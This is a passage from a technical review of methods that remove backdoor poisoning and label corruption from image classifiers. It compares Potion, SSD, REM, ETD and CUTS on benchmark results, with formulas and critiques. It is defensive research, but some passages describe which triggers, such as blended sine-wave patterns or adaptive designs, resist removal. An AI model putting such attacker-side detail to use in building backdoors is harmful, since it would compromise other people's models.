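A clean validation set removes the false damage, because it contains no hidden poison for the edit to correct. Schoepf and colleagues' objection applies to an owner whose only labelled images come from the contaminated dataset. It doesn't seem to apply to the benchmark, because Goel and colleagues used their validation set to estimate accuracy on inputs outside the attack.

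So far in the running example the owner has had no clean data, but she gets some from her check. If she missed no poison among the 5,000 images she examined, 4,950 of them are clean. The model has trained on them, so its accuracy on them will be higher than on new images, but a sharp drop after the edit would still be a warning.

With far fewer clean images, only large losses in accuracy would be detectable. Suppose an edit makes the model wrong on 2% of images it used to get right, and right on 0.5% it used to get wrong, for a true loss of 1.5 points. The standard error of the measured loss is about 0.2 points with 4,950 clean images, 0.7 with 500 and 1.6 with 100. A few hundred images would be enough to detect a 20-point loss, but not to reliably distinguish XLF's average loss of 1.41 points from LF's 2.62.

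Clean images also don't fix the other two faults. They don't contain the trigger, so they can't show whether it has been removed, and the score still rises when the model misclassifies poisoned airplanes.

*Subtract the Corruption* sets the strength of its edit without any clean data. It uses a small set of images to which the owner has added the suspected trigger, and keeps the mildest edit that reduces the attack's success rate on them to 1% or less. This rule doesn't measure ordinary accuracy, so it relies on that edit doing little harm. The 1% limit is sensible only if the set contains almost no real members of the target class, because a model without the backdoor would correctly give those the target label.

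### Setting the threshold from the size of the forget set

Adaptive SSD avoids measuring accuracy altogether. It ranks all the weights by importance ratio and edits a top slice, whose size depends on how much of the training set the owner wants to forget:

$$p=100-\log\!\left(1+100\,\frac{|S_f|}{|S_{tr}|}\right),\qquad \alpha=P_p(r),$$

where $P_p(r)$ is the $p$-th percentile of the importance ratios. The published formula has these ratios upside down, with the training-set importance on top, but the description calls for the weights most specialised to the forget set. With natural logarithms, the rule gives these numbers for a ResNet-18 and 50,000 training images.

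| Images to forget | Share of training set | Share of weights edited | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.002% | about 220 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.095% | about 10,500 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.69% | about 76,000 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 2.4% | about 264,000 |

Schoepf and colleagues offer no guarantee that the rule works and base it on three assumptions. The first is that the frequencies of classes, and of kinds of image within each class, follow a power law, with many rare kinds. The second is that similar examples share weights, so forgetting ten times as many examples requires fewer than ten times as many edits. The third is that the dampening constant can be fixed at 1, because changing it made little difference when they tuned SSD to forget rockets. But a large enough constant prevents any edit, and changing the constant did make a difference in Goel and colleagues' experiments on poison.

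In tests on whole classes, subclasses and random images, Adaptive SSD performed about as well as SSD with tuned settings and avoided some of SSD's failures. After it removed the "baby" class, accuracy on the other classes was 76.10%. Schoepf and colleagues also tried it on an online shop's delivery records, training small networks to predict whether an order would arrive early, on time or late. They assigned random wrong labels to between 0.25% and 10% of the records and gave the method a complete list of those records. With 1% errors, the largest network's accuracy on later orders rose from 86.00% to 86.61%, close to the 86.77% of a retrained network. With 10% errors, it fell from 86.56% to 82.53%. They attribute such drops to the large number of edits and the lack of training afterwards to repair the model.

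The forget set was complete in all these tests, but in the running example the owner has only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, so the rule edits about 10,500 weights instead of 76,000. The trigger is the same however many examples she has found, so an edit one seventh of the size may well leave it working. If she had identified only one image, the rule would change just 220 weights.

She could instead enter an estimate of the total, which is about 500 based on her random check, with a standard error of roughly 70. That error hardly matters, because it only moves the share of edited weights between 0.62% and 0.76%. But a tip-off or an automatic detector wouldn't give her such an estimate. Even the correct total may not give the right threshold, because the rule assumes that more examples require more edits, while poisoned images with a common trigger may all depend on the same few weights. *Potion*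 therefore uses the size of the forget set only to choose a cautious starting point, and uses poison-label accuracy on the identified images to decide when to stop.

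## How much poison is removed, and at what cost

Schoepf and colleagues tested the full Potion method on Goel and colleagues' benchmark, using the same networks, datasets and white-pixel trigger. XLF ranks the weights, and the PTN search lowers the selection threshold until poison-label accuracy on the identified poisoned images falls to a set fraction of its original value. They poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training data and gave the method between one and all of the poisoned images. They compared it with SSD tuned by grid search, retraining without the identified images, and the unedited poisoned model.

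### What "healed" means

The main result is the percentage of poison healed. It compares the edited model's clean-label accuracy on triggered images with that of a model retrained without any of the poison:

$$\text{Healed}=100\times\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(M_u)}{\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}\big(A(S_{tr}\setminus S_m)\big)}.$$

Dividing by the retrained model's accuracy corrects for mistakes the attack didn't cause. A CIFAR-100 network labels about 74% of ordinary images correctly, so an edited model that labels 70% of triggered images correctly scores about 95% on poison removal.

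Before any unlearning, the model already scores 18.24% on average, partly because some triggered images correctly belong to class zero. If the trigger worked every time, those images alone would give a score of about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, or 6% on average. The trigger must therefore have failed on some images, probably most often in the smallest attack, which used 100 poisoned images.

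Experimenters can measure poison removal on either the poisoned training images or new images with the same trigger, and the choice matters little. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measurements across several unlearning methods and found a nearly linear relationship for poison triggers, after excluding models that unlearning had severely damaged.

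### The CIFAR results

The table gives the percentage healed, averaged over both CIFAR datasets and all three amounts of poison. The last column is an estimate that assumes the overall average weights eleven discovery rates equally (the single image and the benchmark's ten steps from 10% to 100%).

| Method | All discovery rates | All poison found | Implied average when some is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
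| No unlearning | 18.24% | | |
| Retraining | 40.68% | 99.99% | about 35% |
| SSD with grid search | 83.41% | 85.89% | about 83% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 94.50% | about 94% |

Potion lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 1.41 percentage points, while SSD lowered it by 5.68. On 10,000 ordinary images, that is 141 extra mistakes with Potion and 568 with SSD.

Retraining's average of 40.68% is a poor guide to how any single retrained model would perform, because retraining does little until the owner has found most of the poison. The REM paper reports that retraining fails more suddenly when the corrupted images share a pattern, because a few leftover examples are enough to teach the model the whole pattern again. The average therefore depends heavily on how much of the poison the experimenters assumed had been found. Retraining would look useless in a benchmark that stopped at 50%,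 and probably excellent in one that covered only 95% to 100%.

Potion's average leaves much less room for very low rates. If a single known image had healed nothing, the other ten rates would have to average more than 100% to give the overall 93.72%. So even one image must have helped in most of the CIFAR settings (again assuming equal weights).

The average damage could still hide a bad case. Two datasets, three amounts of poison and eleven discovery rates make 66 combinations, so one model that lost 20 points of accuracy would add only 0.3 points to the average. An owner repairing a single model would want to know the worst result as well as the mean.

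### Whether the comparison with SSD is fair

Schoepf and colleagues seem to have tested the older method, SSD, fairly. In Goel and colleagues' own runs at 1% poison, SSD lost an average of 6.1 points across the two datasets, close to the 5.68 points in *Potion*, which covers more settings.

But the benchmark's tuning rule did make SSD perform worse. When the owner has found all the poison, SSD with the automatic search comes within 2.55 points of Potion. So about 70% of Potion's lead in this case comes from choosing the threshold better, and the rest from choosing or dampening the weights better.

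SSD heals more than Potion in some settings, but it also damages the model more. This isn't surprising, because PTN stops soon after the trigger stops working, whereas a grid search can settle on a more aggressive edit. Whether the extra healing justifies the damage depends on how many inputs carry the trigger. Suppose an edit heals 5 more points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 2 more points. If all mistakes are equally bad, the edit is better only when more than about 29% of inputs carry the trigger, and in most uses almost none would. The threshold is lower if the attacker's chosen mistake is far worse than an ordinary one, as when a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit.

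### The gap that remains when all the poison is known

When all the poisoned data is known, retraining scores 99.99% because it produces the reference model, apart from rounding. Potion scores 94.50% with the same complete list, so its 5.5-point shortfall can't come from undiscovered poisoned data.

The edit's general damage to accuracy explains some of the gap. The unedited networks get about 82% of ordinary images right on average, so if the edit lowers accuracy on triggered images by the same 1.41 points as on ordinary ones, the healed score falls by about 1.7 points. One possible reason for the remaining gap of nearly 4 points is that the search stops while the trigger still works on some images. Another is that Potion does no training afterwards to repair the weights it has shrunk. The REM paper attributes much of the accuracy that SSD and Potion lose to this missing step.

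If the owner has found all the poison, her retain set is clean, and a little fine-tuning on it would probably close part of the gap. But if she knew the set was clean, she could retrain on it instead. If it still contains hidden poison, fine-tuning risks bringing the trigger back.

In the table, retraining heals about 5.5 points more than Potion if she has found all the poisoned images, and about 59 points less on average if she hasn't. Based on healing alone, retraining is the better choice only if she is more than roughly 91% sure that her list is complete. The real threshold is probably somewhat lower, because missing a handful of poisoned images may do no harm. It should also be lower if she cares a lot about the 1.41 points of ordinary accuracy, and higher if retraining is expensive.

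### Harder triggers and larger data

White pixels in a fixed corner suit Potion well, so Schoepf and colleagues also tried three triggers on a vision transformer, using Imagenette and the full ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. They used the BadNets trigger again, a sine wave laid over the whole picture that looks like faint stripes, and a trigger that moves between corners.

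The sine wave trigger was the hardest to remove. Potion healed 80.78% on Imagenette and 68.00% on ImageNet, well below its CIFAR average. The low scores can't be due to the stripes making pictures harder to recognise, because the retrained reference model has to classify the striped pictures too.

Schoepf and colleagues suggest that blended triggers are harder to isolate, which fits how dampening works. A network needs to detect stripes and repeated textures in ordinary photographs, so some of the weights that respond to the sine wave will also matter for zebras and window blinds. By the earlier dilution calculation with 1% poison, a weight that matters a twentieth as much for clean images as for poisoned ones has a ratio of about 17, so it is dampened at a threshold of 10. If it matters a fifth as much for clean images, the ratio is just under 5 and the weight is left unchanged. Lowering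 the threshold would dampen this weight, but also many that have no part in the backdoor.

Dataset size alone doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation. Moving from Imagenette to ImageNet lowered the score by almost 13 points with the sine wave but by less than one point with the moving trigger. The cause of the remaining failures can't be determined from these scores alone. A triggered photograph of a dog counts as unhealed if the model still gives the attacker's label, but also if it gives some third label because the edit has damaged its ability to process texture. The backdoor still works only in the first case, since in the second the model is just bad at classifying striped pictures. Plotting the importance ratios for the three triggers side by side would test the explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, the sine wave should produce far fewer extreme ratios than the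 white pixels.

On the moving trigger, Potion's healed scores are 97.67% on Imagenette and 96.87% on ImageNet, higher than its scores on CIFAR. But the untouched models already scored 56.33% and 53.81%, so the attack was only about half effective. Comparing the share of the available improvement that Potion achieved is therefore fairer than comparing raw scores.

| Test | Before the edit | After Potion | Share of the possible improvement |
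|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR average, white pixels | 18.24% | 93.72% | 92% |
| Imagenette, moving trigger | 56.33% | 97.67% | 95% |
| ImageNet, moving trigger | 53.81% | 96.87% | 93% |

Measured this way, Potion does about as well on the moving trigger as on the fixed one. That is a good result, since the model is a different kind of network and the pattern has no fixed position. A stronger attack would make the result more convincing, because a backdoor that the model has only partly learned may be easier to remove.

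Goel and colleagues had asked for tests against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the unlearning method and designs the poison to survive it. The sine wave spreads the trigger over the whole image, which makes it harder to remove by dampening, but an attacker targeting Potion could presumably choose a more resistant pattern, such as one that relies as much as possible on weights essential to the model.

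### Starting from one known image

With a single identified image, Potion healed most of the BadNets poison on Imagenette but none of the moving-trigger poison. On the moving-trigger test, a healed score of about 55% would mean no improvement, even though it looks like partial success.

A single picture shows the trigger in only one place. A vision transformer adds position information to each patch of the image, so the weights that link a white patch in the bottom right corner to the attacker's label may differ from those that link one in the top left. An edit based on the bottom-right example would then leave the top-left link intact. Potion did well on this trigger when it had more examples, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

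If the attacker uses all four corners equally often, ten randomly chosen poisoned images have a 78% chance of including every corner, and twenty have a 99% chance. An owner with a few dozen poisoned images therefore probably has examples of every corner, unless her images all come from a tip-off about one website and the attacker used a different corner on each site.

With one known image, the search can also stop too early, whatever the trigger. Poison-label accuracy is then either 100% or 0%, so the search stops as soon as that one prediction changes. The weights that memorise the image have ratios of up to 50,000, compared with up to 1,000 when 50 images are known, so a search that starts from the highest ratios will reach them first. If shrinking those weights is enough to change the prediction, the search ends with the trigger untouched, and the owner sees the same poison-label accuracy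 as if the trigger had been removed.

The successful tests show that this doesn't always happen, perhaps partly because a network that has learned a strong general trigger has little need to memorise each poisoned image as well. But an owner with only one example has no second triggered image to check. She could make one by copying the white pixels onto another photograph, if she can see what the trigger is.

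### Tests by other researchers

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated Potion's results on poison triggers. The REM paper comes closest, but its first author also led the work on Potion. It treats Potion as the state of the art for this task and reports that Potion excels at removing triggers. Its experiments used the same kind of trigger as before, on a ResNet-9 with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on an Imagenette model with 100 corrupted images.

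Potion's numbers are much worse in that paper's summary tables. On the full-sized ResNet-9, it left the models with an average ordinary accuracy of 55.78%, compared with 90.87% before unlearning. But each average combines the trigger with two kinds of mislabelling that Potion wasn't designed for, and Schoepf and colleagues attribute the poor overall result to those. The averages therefore can't be used to show that Potion fails on triggers or to confirm the 93.72%.

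The same paper reports that Potion ran out of memory on a vision transformer, using a graphics card with 40 gigabytes. The transformer had only four layers, so its weights shouldn't have been the problem. The cause may have been the batch size of 2,048 images, in which case smaller batches would fix it. As a result, the experiments don't provide a second test of Potion on this kind of network.

Work from other groups mostly concerns SSD. Li and colleagues gave each method in their comparison a complete list of 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, equal to a tenth of the training set's size, and tried to clean a ResNet-18. Eighteen of the 23 methods, including SSD, made the backdoor largely ineffective and kept accuracy high. This is encouraging for dampening at a higher poisoning rate than the original benchmark used. However, they measured how often the attacker still got his label, which is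 an easier standard to meet than healing. Many simpler methods also work with a complete list, so the result provides little evidence about the case for which Potion was built.

Pawelczyk and colleagues included SSD in their negative verdict on unlearning, but they didn't test Potion. Newatia and colleagues, who include SSD in their corrective tests, write that existing methods degrade rapidly once the discovery rate falls below 80%. That claim is too broad for dampening, because SSD worked at a discovery rate of 10% and Potion's healing hardly depends on the rate.

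The evidence for Potion's headline figure comes from one research group. It is strongest for a fixed patch of pixels in small images with up to 2% of the data poisoned. An independent test with hidden poison above 10% would be especially useful because, according to the dilution calculation, trigger weights should then start to fall below the usual threshold. PTN can lower the threshold to reach them, but no published result shows how much that would reduce ordinary accuracy.

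## Corrupted data without a shared pattern, and the REM method

Potion works because every poisoned image has the same trigger and the same false label. Most errors in real datasets are less uniform. One annotator might label one frog as a truck and the next as a ship, while another misreads the guidelines and consistently mixes up two similar classes. As with poisoned images, the owner will usually find only some of these errors, but using Potion to remove them can severely damage the model.

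Schoepf and colleagues presented a method for this wider problem, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), at the ICLR conference in 2026. They argue that whether unlearning fails depends on both the discovery rate and how much the corrupted examples resemble one another, which they call statistical regularity.

### Measuring regularity

The experiments cover three kinds of corruption. Random mislabelling assigns random wrong labels to randomly chosen images and has low regularity. Interclass confusion, which SSD couldn't correct, swaps labels between cats and dogs and has medium regularity. The white-pixel trigger has high regularity.

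As a measure, Schoepf and colleagues recommend the consistency score, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020). To score an example, an experimenter leaves it out, trains many models on random subsets of the other data and counts how often they predict its label anyway. Adapted to corrupted data, the score is

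$$C(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{n}\;\mathbb{E}_{D\subset S_m,\,|D|=n}\Pr\big[f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big],$$

where $f(x;D)$ is the prediction of a model trained on $D$, and $y$ is the false label. A triggered frog labelled "airplane" scores close to 1, because the other poisoned images teach the model that white pixels mean "airplane". A frog with a random wrong label scores about one in nine, because the other errors reveal nothing about it.

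Whether interclass confusion counts as "medium" depends on which data the models train on. The formula draws its training subsets only from the corrupted images, in which every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". A model could learn that reversal quite well, so the score would be closer to the trigger's score than to the score for random errors. If the subsets came from the whole training set instead, correctly labelled cats would outnumber mislabelled ones by about nine to one in the REM experiments, and the score would be low.

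### Why regularity cuts both ways

A few hidden triggered images are enough to undo retraining, but hidden random errors mostly affect only themselves. If the owner finds half of the random errors and retrains, she fixes roughly half of the problem. Goel and colleagues similarly found that, with swapped classes, retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the mislabelled images.

Random errors also do less harm to users. Schoepf and colleagues found little connection between a model's accuracy on randomly mislabelled training images and its accuracy on new images, so they measured healing on the training images throughout. Their "healed" score is the percentage of corrupted training images that the model labels correctly. Potion's score also divides by a retrained model's accuracy, but this one does not. For random errors, a high score mainly means that the model has stopped repeating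 mistakes in its training set.

A network can use the same few weights for all the triggered images, but it has to memorise each random error separately. The weights that memorise a known mislabelled frog may play no part in memorising a hidden mislabelled ship, and 1,000 such errors can occupy a large part of the network. Judging by the importance ratios, the confusion between swapped classes also seems to be spread widely.

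### Dampening without a trigger

Goel and colleagues found that SSD damaged the model without correcting the swapped classes. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 1.63 percentage points in CIFAR-10 and by 5.43 points in CIFAR-100, where the swapped classes were maples and oaks.

Potion does more damage. If it kept about 89% ordinary accuracy on the trigger task, as its earlier results suggest, then its overall average of 55.78% on the full-size ResNet-9 means it averaged about 39% on the two label-only tasks. The paper's combined score, which multiplies healing by ordinary accuracy in each run and then averages the results, supports this uneven split. Potion's combined score is 37.13%, but multiplying its average healing by its average accuracy gives only 26%. This gap arises when some runs do well on both measures and others do badly on both.

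The PTN search probably makes the collapse worse. If it can't find a compact set of weights behind the false labels, it keeps lowering the threshold until the model's predictions are random. Random predictions match a false label only about a tenth of the time, so the search stops as if it had succeeded. The grid search for SSD also weighed validation accuracy, so it could select a mild, ineffective edit instead.

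In the first paper on Potion, Schoepf and colleagues left label switching out of their experiments because, they argued, the model has to memorise each wrong label individually. If the errors have nothing in common, unlearning the known ones won't correct the others. They therefore thought that such errors could be unlearned only from a complete list. They applied the same argument to interclass confusion, but that seems too strong, since cats labelled "dog" do have something in common.

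### Example-Tied Dropout

Known random errors provide little information about hidden ones, but a method may not need that information if it can stop the network from using anything it has memorised about individual images. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* with a training procedure called Example-Tied Dropout (ETD).

ETD divides the neurons in each layer into two groups. Every image uses all the generalisation neurons. Each image also has its own fixed, randomly chosen subset of the memorisation neurons, called its mask, and the rest of that group is switched off for it. If $h_{\text{gen}}$ and $h_{\text{mem}}$ are the outputs of the two groups, the layer passes on

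$$\big(h_{\text{gen}},\; m_i\odot h_{\text{mem}}\big)$$

for image $i$, where $m_i$ is a list of zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. After training, the owner sets every mask to zero.

The generalisation neurons can learn what frogs look like, because thousands of images train them in the same direction. A single frog labelled "truck" conflicts with all the other frogs, so the network can most easily store that exception in the memorisation neurons assigned to that image. Removing the memorisation neurons then removes much of what the network learned about the exception. In the REM experiments, each mask switches on 20% of the memorisation neurons, so each neuron is active for about 10,000 of the 50,000 images. Each image has its own combination of neurons, but shares every neuron in it with other images.

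ETD can't remove a trigger. White pixels that always appear with the label "airplane" are useful for predicting that label, so the network learns them as a general feature, stored in the generalisation neurons with everything else it has learned about airplanes.

Schoepf and colleagues tested ETD on a half-width ResNet-9 with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, none of which had been identified as corrupted. Averaged over the three kinds of corruption, an ordinary network labeled 35.33% of the corrupted images correctly, while an ETD network labeled 56.97% correctly. Since ETD doesn't help with triggers, the whole gain must come from the other two tasks, where the averages imply that accuracy rose from about 48% to about 80%.

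This is the clearest evidence that hidden mislabelling can be repaired without a complete list of the mislabelled examples. The Potion paper's argument still holds in a narrower form, because ETD learns nothing about the hidden errors from the known ones.

The owner has to use ETD during the original training, so it can't help with a model she already has. It also lowers ordinary accuracy, from 89.94% to 88.00%, because it removes what the network has memorised about unusual but correctly labelled images and because the network in training doesn't match the one in use. A smaller network has a similar effect, since it has less room for exceptions. Halving the width of the ordinary ResNet-9 more than doubled its 15.24% accuracy on corrupted images and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.93 points.

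### How REM works

REM uses a similar division of the network but adds it after training. Repairing a damaged model means training on data that contain hidden corruption, so REM lets the model relearn the corruption in new neurons and then deletes those neurons.

REM first adds randomly initialised channels to each convolutional layer, or extra units around the feed-forward layers of a transformer. The original weights are $\theta_1$ and the new ones are $\theta_2$.

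It then removes the corruption from $\theta_1$, using only the identified examples. Gradient ascent could do this by pushing down the probability of each false label, but it pushes just as hard after the label has become unlikely, and the model can collapse. REM uses Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed for language models to prevent that collapse. Let $R$ be the probability that $\theta_1$ now gives to the false label, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimises

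$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S_f}\log\!\big(1+R^{\beta}\big),\qquad R=\frac{p_{\theta_1}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The gradient of this loss is the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2R^\beta/(1+R^\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, as in REM, the factor is 1 at the start. It falls to 0.18 when the false label has a tenth of its original probability and to 0.02 when it has a hundredth, so the updates shrink as the false label becomes less likely. REM adapts Potion's stopping rule and ends this step when the model gives the false label to fewer than 20% of the identified images.

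By now the model has lost some of its ordinary accuracy. REM repairs it by training $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ together on the whole training set, including the identified corrupted images with their false labels. Each image passes through all of $\theta_1$ and through a path in $\theta_2$ set by its mask. Unlike ETD, REM gives all the identified corrupted images the same mask and every other image a random one. The identified images therefore train a single path, which Schoepf and colleagues describe as a channel for the corruption, to produce the false labels.

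During the repair, NPO continues to act on $\theta_1$ alone, as a barrier against relearning. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S_{tr}}\log\!\big(1+R_{+}^{\beta}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}},$$

where $R_+$ is the corresponding ratio for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ together. The first term makes the given labels more likely in the expanded network, and the second makes the false labels less likely in the original part. The equation in the paper has cross-entropy losses in place of these probabilities. A loss falls as the probability rises, so minimising the printed version would reverse both effects, and an implementer should check the signs against the released code.

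REM repeats removal and repair for up to ten epochs and then deletes $\theta_2$.

Hidden poisoned images have random masks, since nobody knows that they belong in the channel. Each mask activates 20% of the new neurons, so a hidden image uses on average a fifth of the neurons in the channel. If those neurons already link the white pixels to "airplane", they account for part of the image's false label and leave less for $\theta_1$ to relearn. The overlap is only partial, so some of the corruption can still return. To measure this effect, Schoepf and colleagues also ran an ideal version in which every corrupted image is identified before the masks are assigned. It did somewhat better than REM.

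In one test at 50% discovery, the original part of the network initially gave 99.0% of the poisoned images their false label. After five epochs, it did so for only about 10%, while the expanded network still produced the false labels. They describe 10% as chance, but a fully healed model would also score about 10%, because about a tenth of the poisoned images really are airplanes.

### How REM compares

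The main experiments use half-width networks, so that the new neurons bring them back to full size. They train the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a small vision transformer on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of photographed digits. Each dataset had 1,000 corrupted images. The table gives average percentages over the three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%.

| Method | Healed, ResNet-9 | Ordinary accuracy, ResNet-9 | Combined, ResNet-9 | Combined, transformer |
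|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 | 73.27 |
| NPO alone | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 | 65.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 | 55.50 | 67.14 |
| ETD alone | 56.97 | 88.00 | 50.11 | 51.41 |
| Retraining | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 | 56.36 |
| SCRUB | 47.09 | 90.71 | 42.69 | 55.29 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 | – |
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 | 51.02 |

REM has the best combined score on both networks and keeps ordinary accuracy close to that of the untouched ResNet-9. Its lead is smaller on the transformer, which had memorised fewer of the label errors. REM also came first on Imagenette with only 100 corrupted images, scoring 60.98%, compared with 54.52% for SCRUB and 42.61% for Potion. SCRUB's second place fits the earlier explanation of its failures, since a smaller amount of hidden corruption is less able to restore a trigger.

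An owner with an ordinary full-size model should expect a worse result than the table shows. When REM started from the full-width ResNet-9, its combined score was 59.65%, lower than on the half-width network. REM improved the full-width model by slightly more, but that model had memorised far more of the corruption and scored only 13.78% before unlearning.

These averages don't settle whether REM beats Potion on triggers. Schoepf and colleagues claim that REM performs well or equally well on every task, but Potion's earlier scores on the white-pixel trigger left little room for improvement. An owner who knows her data contain a fixed patch of pixels has no strong reason to switch from Potion, but REM is much safer if she doesn't know what kind of corruption she has.

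Potion's low ranking also depends on the experimental setup. In a further ResNet-9 experiment with masks a quarter of the size, its combined score was 67.68%, second only to REM's 76.38%. Potion has no masks of its own, and it probably did well here because these networks had ETD training, which had already dealt with many of the label errors. But it scored only 51.30% on ETD networks with the larger masks. Schoepf and colleagues write that mask size changes the results little, which is true of REM but not of Potion.

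When half of the randomly mislabelled images were identified, REM healed 77.2%, 77.4% and 75.2% of all the mislabelled images in three runs with different random seeds. If REM corrects the identified half about 89% of the time, which is how often it labels new images correctly, it must correct about 64% of the hidden half. However, the half-width network gave about 48% of the corrupted images in the label-only tasks their correct labels before any unlearning. If these runs used that network, REM healed perhaps one in six of the hidden errors beyond those the model already got right.

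The most plausible explanation for this gain is that, as with ETD, an unknown error can move into its own random path in the new neurons, whatever the other errors look like. REM can therefore correct some unknown errors even if the known random errors reveal little about them.

### Which steps matter

Schoepf and colleagues removed parts of REM to see what each contributes on the half-width ResNet-9.

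| Version | Healed | Ordinary accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 |
| No NPO during repair | 78.94 | 90.55 | 71.38 |
| No redirection, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set | 77.31 | 90.39 | 69.82 |
| NPO alone, no repair | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 |

Redirection improves the scores in the table less than one would expect from the REM paper, which concludes that it is essential. Fine-tuning with continued NPO raises the combined score by 13.4 points over NPO alone, and adding the new neurons for redirection raises it by only another 3.6. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.9 and 1.4 points, so the evidence that redirection helps on these networks is not very strong. The evidence is stronger on networks with ETD training, where redirection adds 4.5 points and the standard errors are smaller.

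The average could still mask a larger benefit for triggers at low discovery rates, where redirection should matter most. But the version without new neurons also fine-tunes on hidden corruption and does much better than SCRUB. One difference is that Goel and colleagues stopped SCRUB's forgetting step after a fifth of the training, whereas NPO trains against the false labels throughout. Continuing to forget may prevent much of the relearning, even without redirection.

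Training the original network with ETD made little difference to REM's combined score, which was 73.19%. Healing rose by about two points, but ordinary accuracy fell by two and a half. The NPO barrier stopped helping on these networks.

### Costs and limits

REM needs the full training set during unlearning, whereas Potion can work from stored importances and the identified poison. An owner who has lost the training data, or no longer has permission to use it, can't run REM.

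On CIFAR-10, REM took 10.7% of the original training time, which is between Potion's 9.1% and SCRUB's 14.0%. NPO and gradient ascent took only 0.2%, because they don't repair the model. REM has to hold the extra neurons in memory while it runs, but the final model is no larger than the original.

The owner has to choose the number of new neurons, the size of the masks, $\beta$, the stopping level, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The experiments used the same main settings for every kind of corruption, which is encouraging because the owner may not know which kind she has. But all the experiments used images with ten classes. The stopping level should be above chance and below the model's normal accuracy, so 20% would be too low for a task with two classes, such as the cancer scans.

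Schoepf and colleagues expect REM to work on larger models, partly because other researchers have used a procedure like ETD to stop language models from memorising text verbatim. But that work was about preventing memorisation during training, and Schoepf and colleagues didn't test REM on language models.

### A later alternative

*Subtract the Corruption* proposes a method called CUTS that also covers both triggers and wrong labels but uses none of the original training data. The owner builds a small set of new examples with the suspected corruption, for instance by giving random labels to fresh images. She briefly trains the corrupted model on them, which makes its fault worse, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

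$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-c\,(\theta_{\text{worse}}-\theta),$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the correction. Because no list of errors enters the formula, hidden random errors are no harder to correct than known ones.

CUTS works best on pretrained models. With CLIP, a large image encoder, it recovered on average 69.4% of the test accuracy lost to wrong labels. On networks trained from scratch, it recovered 34.7%, slightly more than the 31.3% recovered by fine-tuning on a small set of correctly labelled images. The benchmark's ResNet-9 is also trained from scratch.

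*Subtract the Corruption* also reports that CUTS outperformed Potion at removing triggers from CLIP. On a measure that multiplies ordinary accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack fails, CUTS averaged 90.3% and Potion 54.5%. Potion did well on CIFAR-10 with 2% of the data poisoned, but with 10% poisoned its ordinary accuracy fell to 10.5%, about chance. That drop is consistent with the dilution calculation for heavily poisoned data. But the comparison isn't a clean test of Potion, because it gave Potion newly made triggered images and treated it as needing no other data, although Potion's importance ratio depends on the whole training set.

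The main comparison doesn't include REM, so it doesn't show which of the two does better when the owner still has her training data.

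## Finding the hidden poison first, or working without a list of it

Potion and REM are designed to repair a model even when the owner's list of poisoned images is incomplete. The owner could instead try to complete the list, or use a method that needs something other than a list.

### Why a small sample may not reveal the rest

One way to complete the list of poisoned images is to train a detector on the 50 known ones and run it over the rest of the training set. However, Goel and colleagues warned that a small sample may not be enough to find subtle poison in high-dimensional data.

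An idealised calculation, not taken from their paper, shows the difficulty. Suppose each image is 3,072 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds the same faint pattern to every poisoned image. The pattern shifts each number by about 0.054, giving it a total length of 3. A detector that knew the pattern could catch 90% of the poison while wrongly flagging about 4% of the clean images.

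The owner doesn't know the pattern, so she has to estimate it by averaging her 50 images. The average still contains noise of length $\sqrt{3072/50}\approx 7.8$, more than twice the length of the pattern. To catch 90% of the poison with this estimate, she would have to flag about 58% of the clean images. If she could average all 500 poisoned images, she would have to flag about 15%.

This argument doesn't apply to white pixels, because they change a few numbers by a large amount, which anyone comparing several poisoned images would notice. The calculation also assumes that the detector learns only from the 50 images. But the poisoned model trained on all 500, so its weights contain information about the pattern that her sample lacks.

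### Tracing the poison from one wrong answer

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to find the poison. The model's owner doesn't need to have found any poisoned training images. She starts with one input that the model got wrong because of the trigger, such as a stop sign that a car classified as a speed limit sign, and looks for the training images that caused the mistake.

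Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. The exact answer would require retraining the model once without each example, or 50,000 times for CIFAR-10. The estimate uses gradients at the trained weights instead. Let $g_{te}$ be the gradient of the loss on the test input, $g_i$ the gradient on training image $i$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Then

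$$\text{Infl}(i)=g_{te}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

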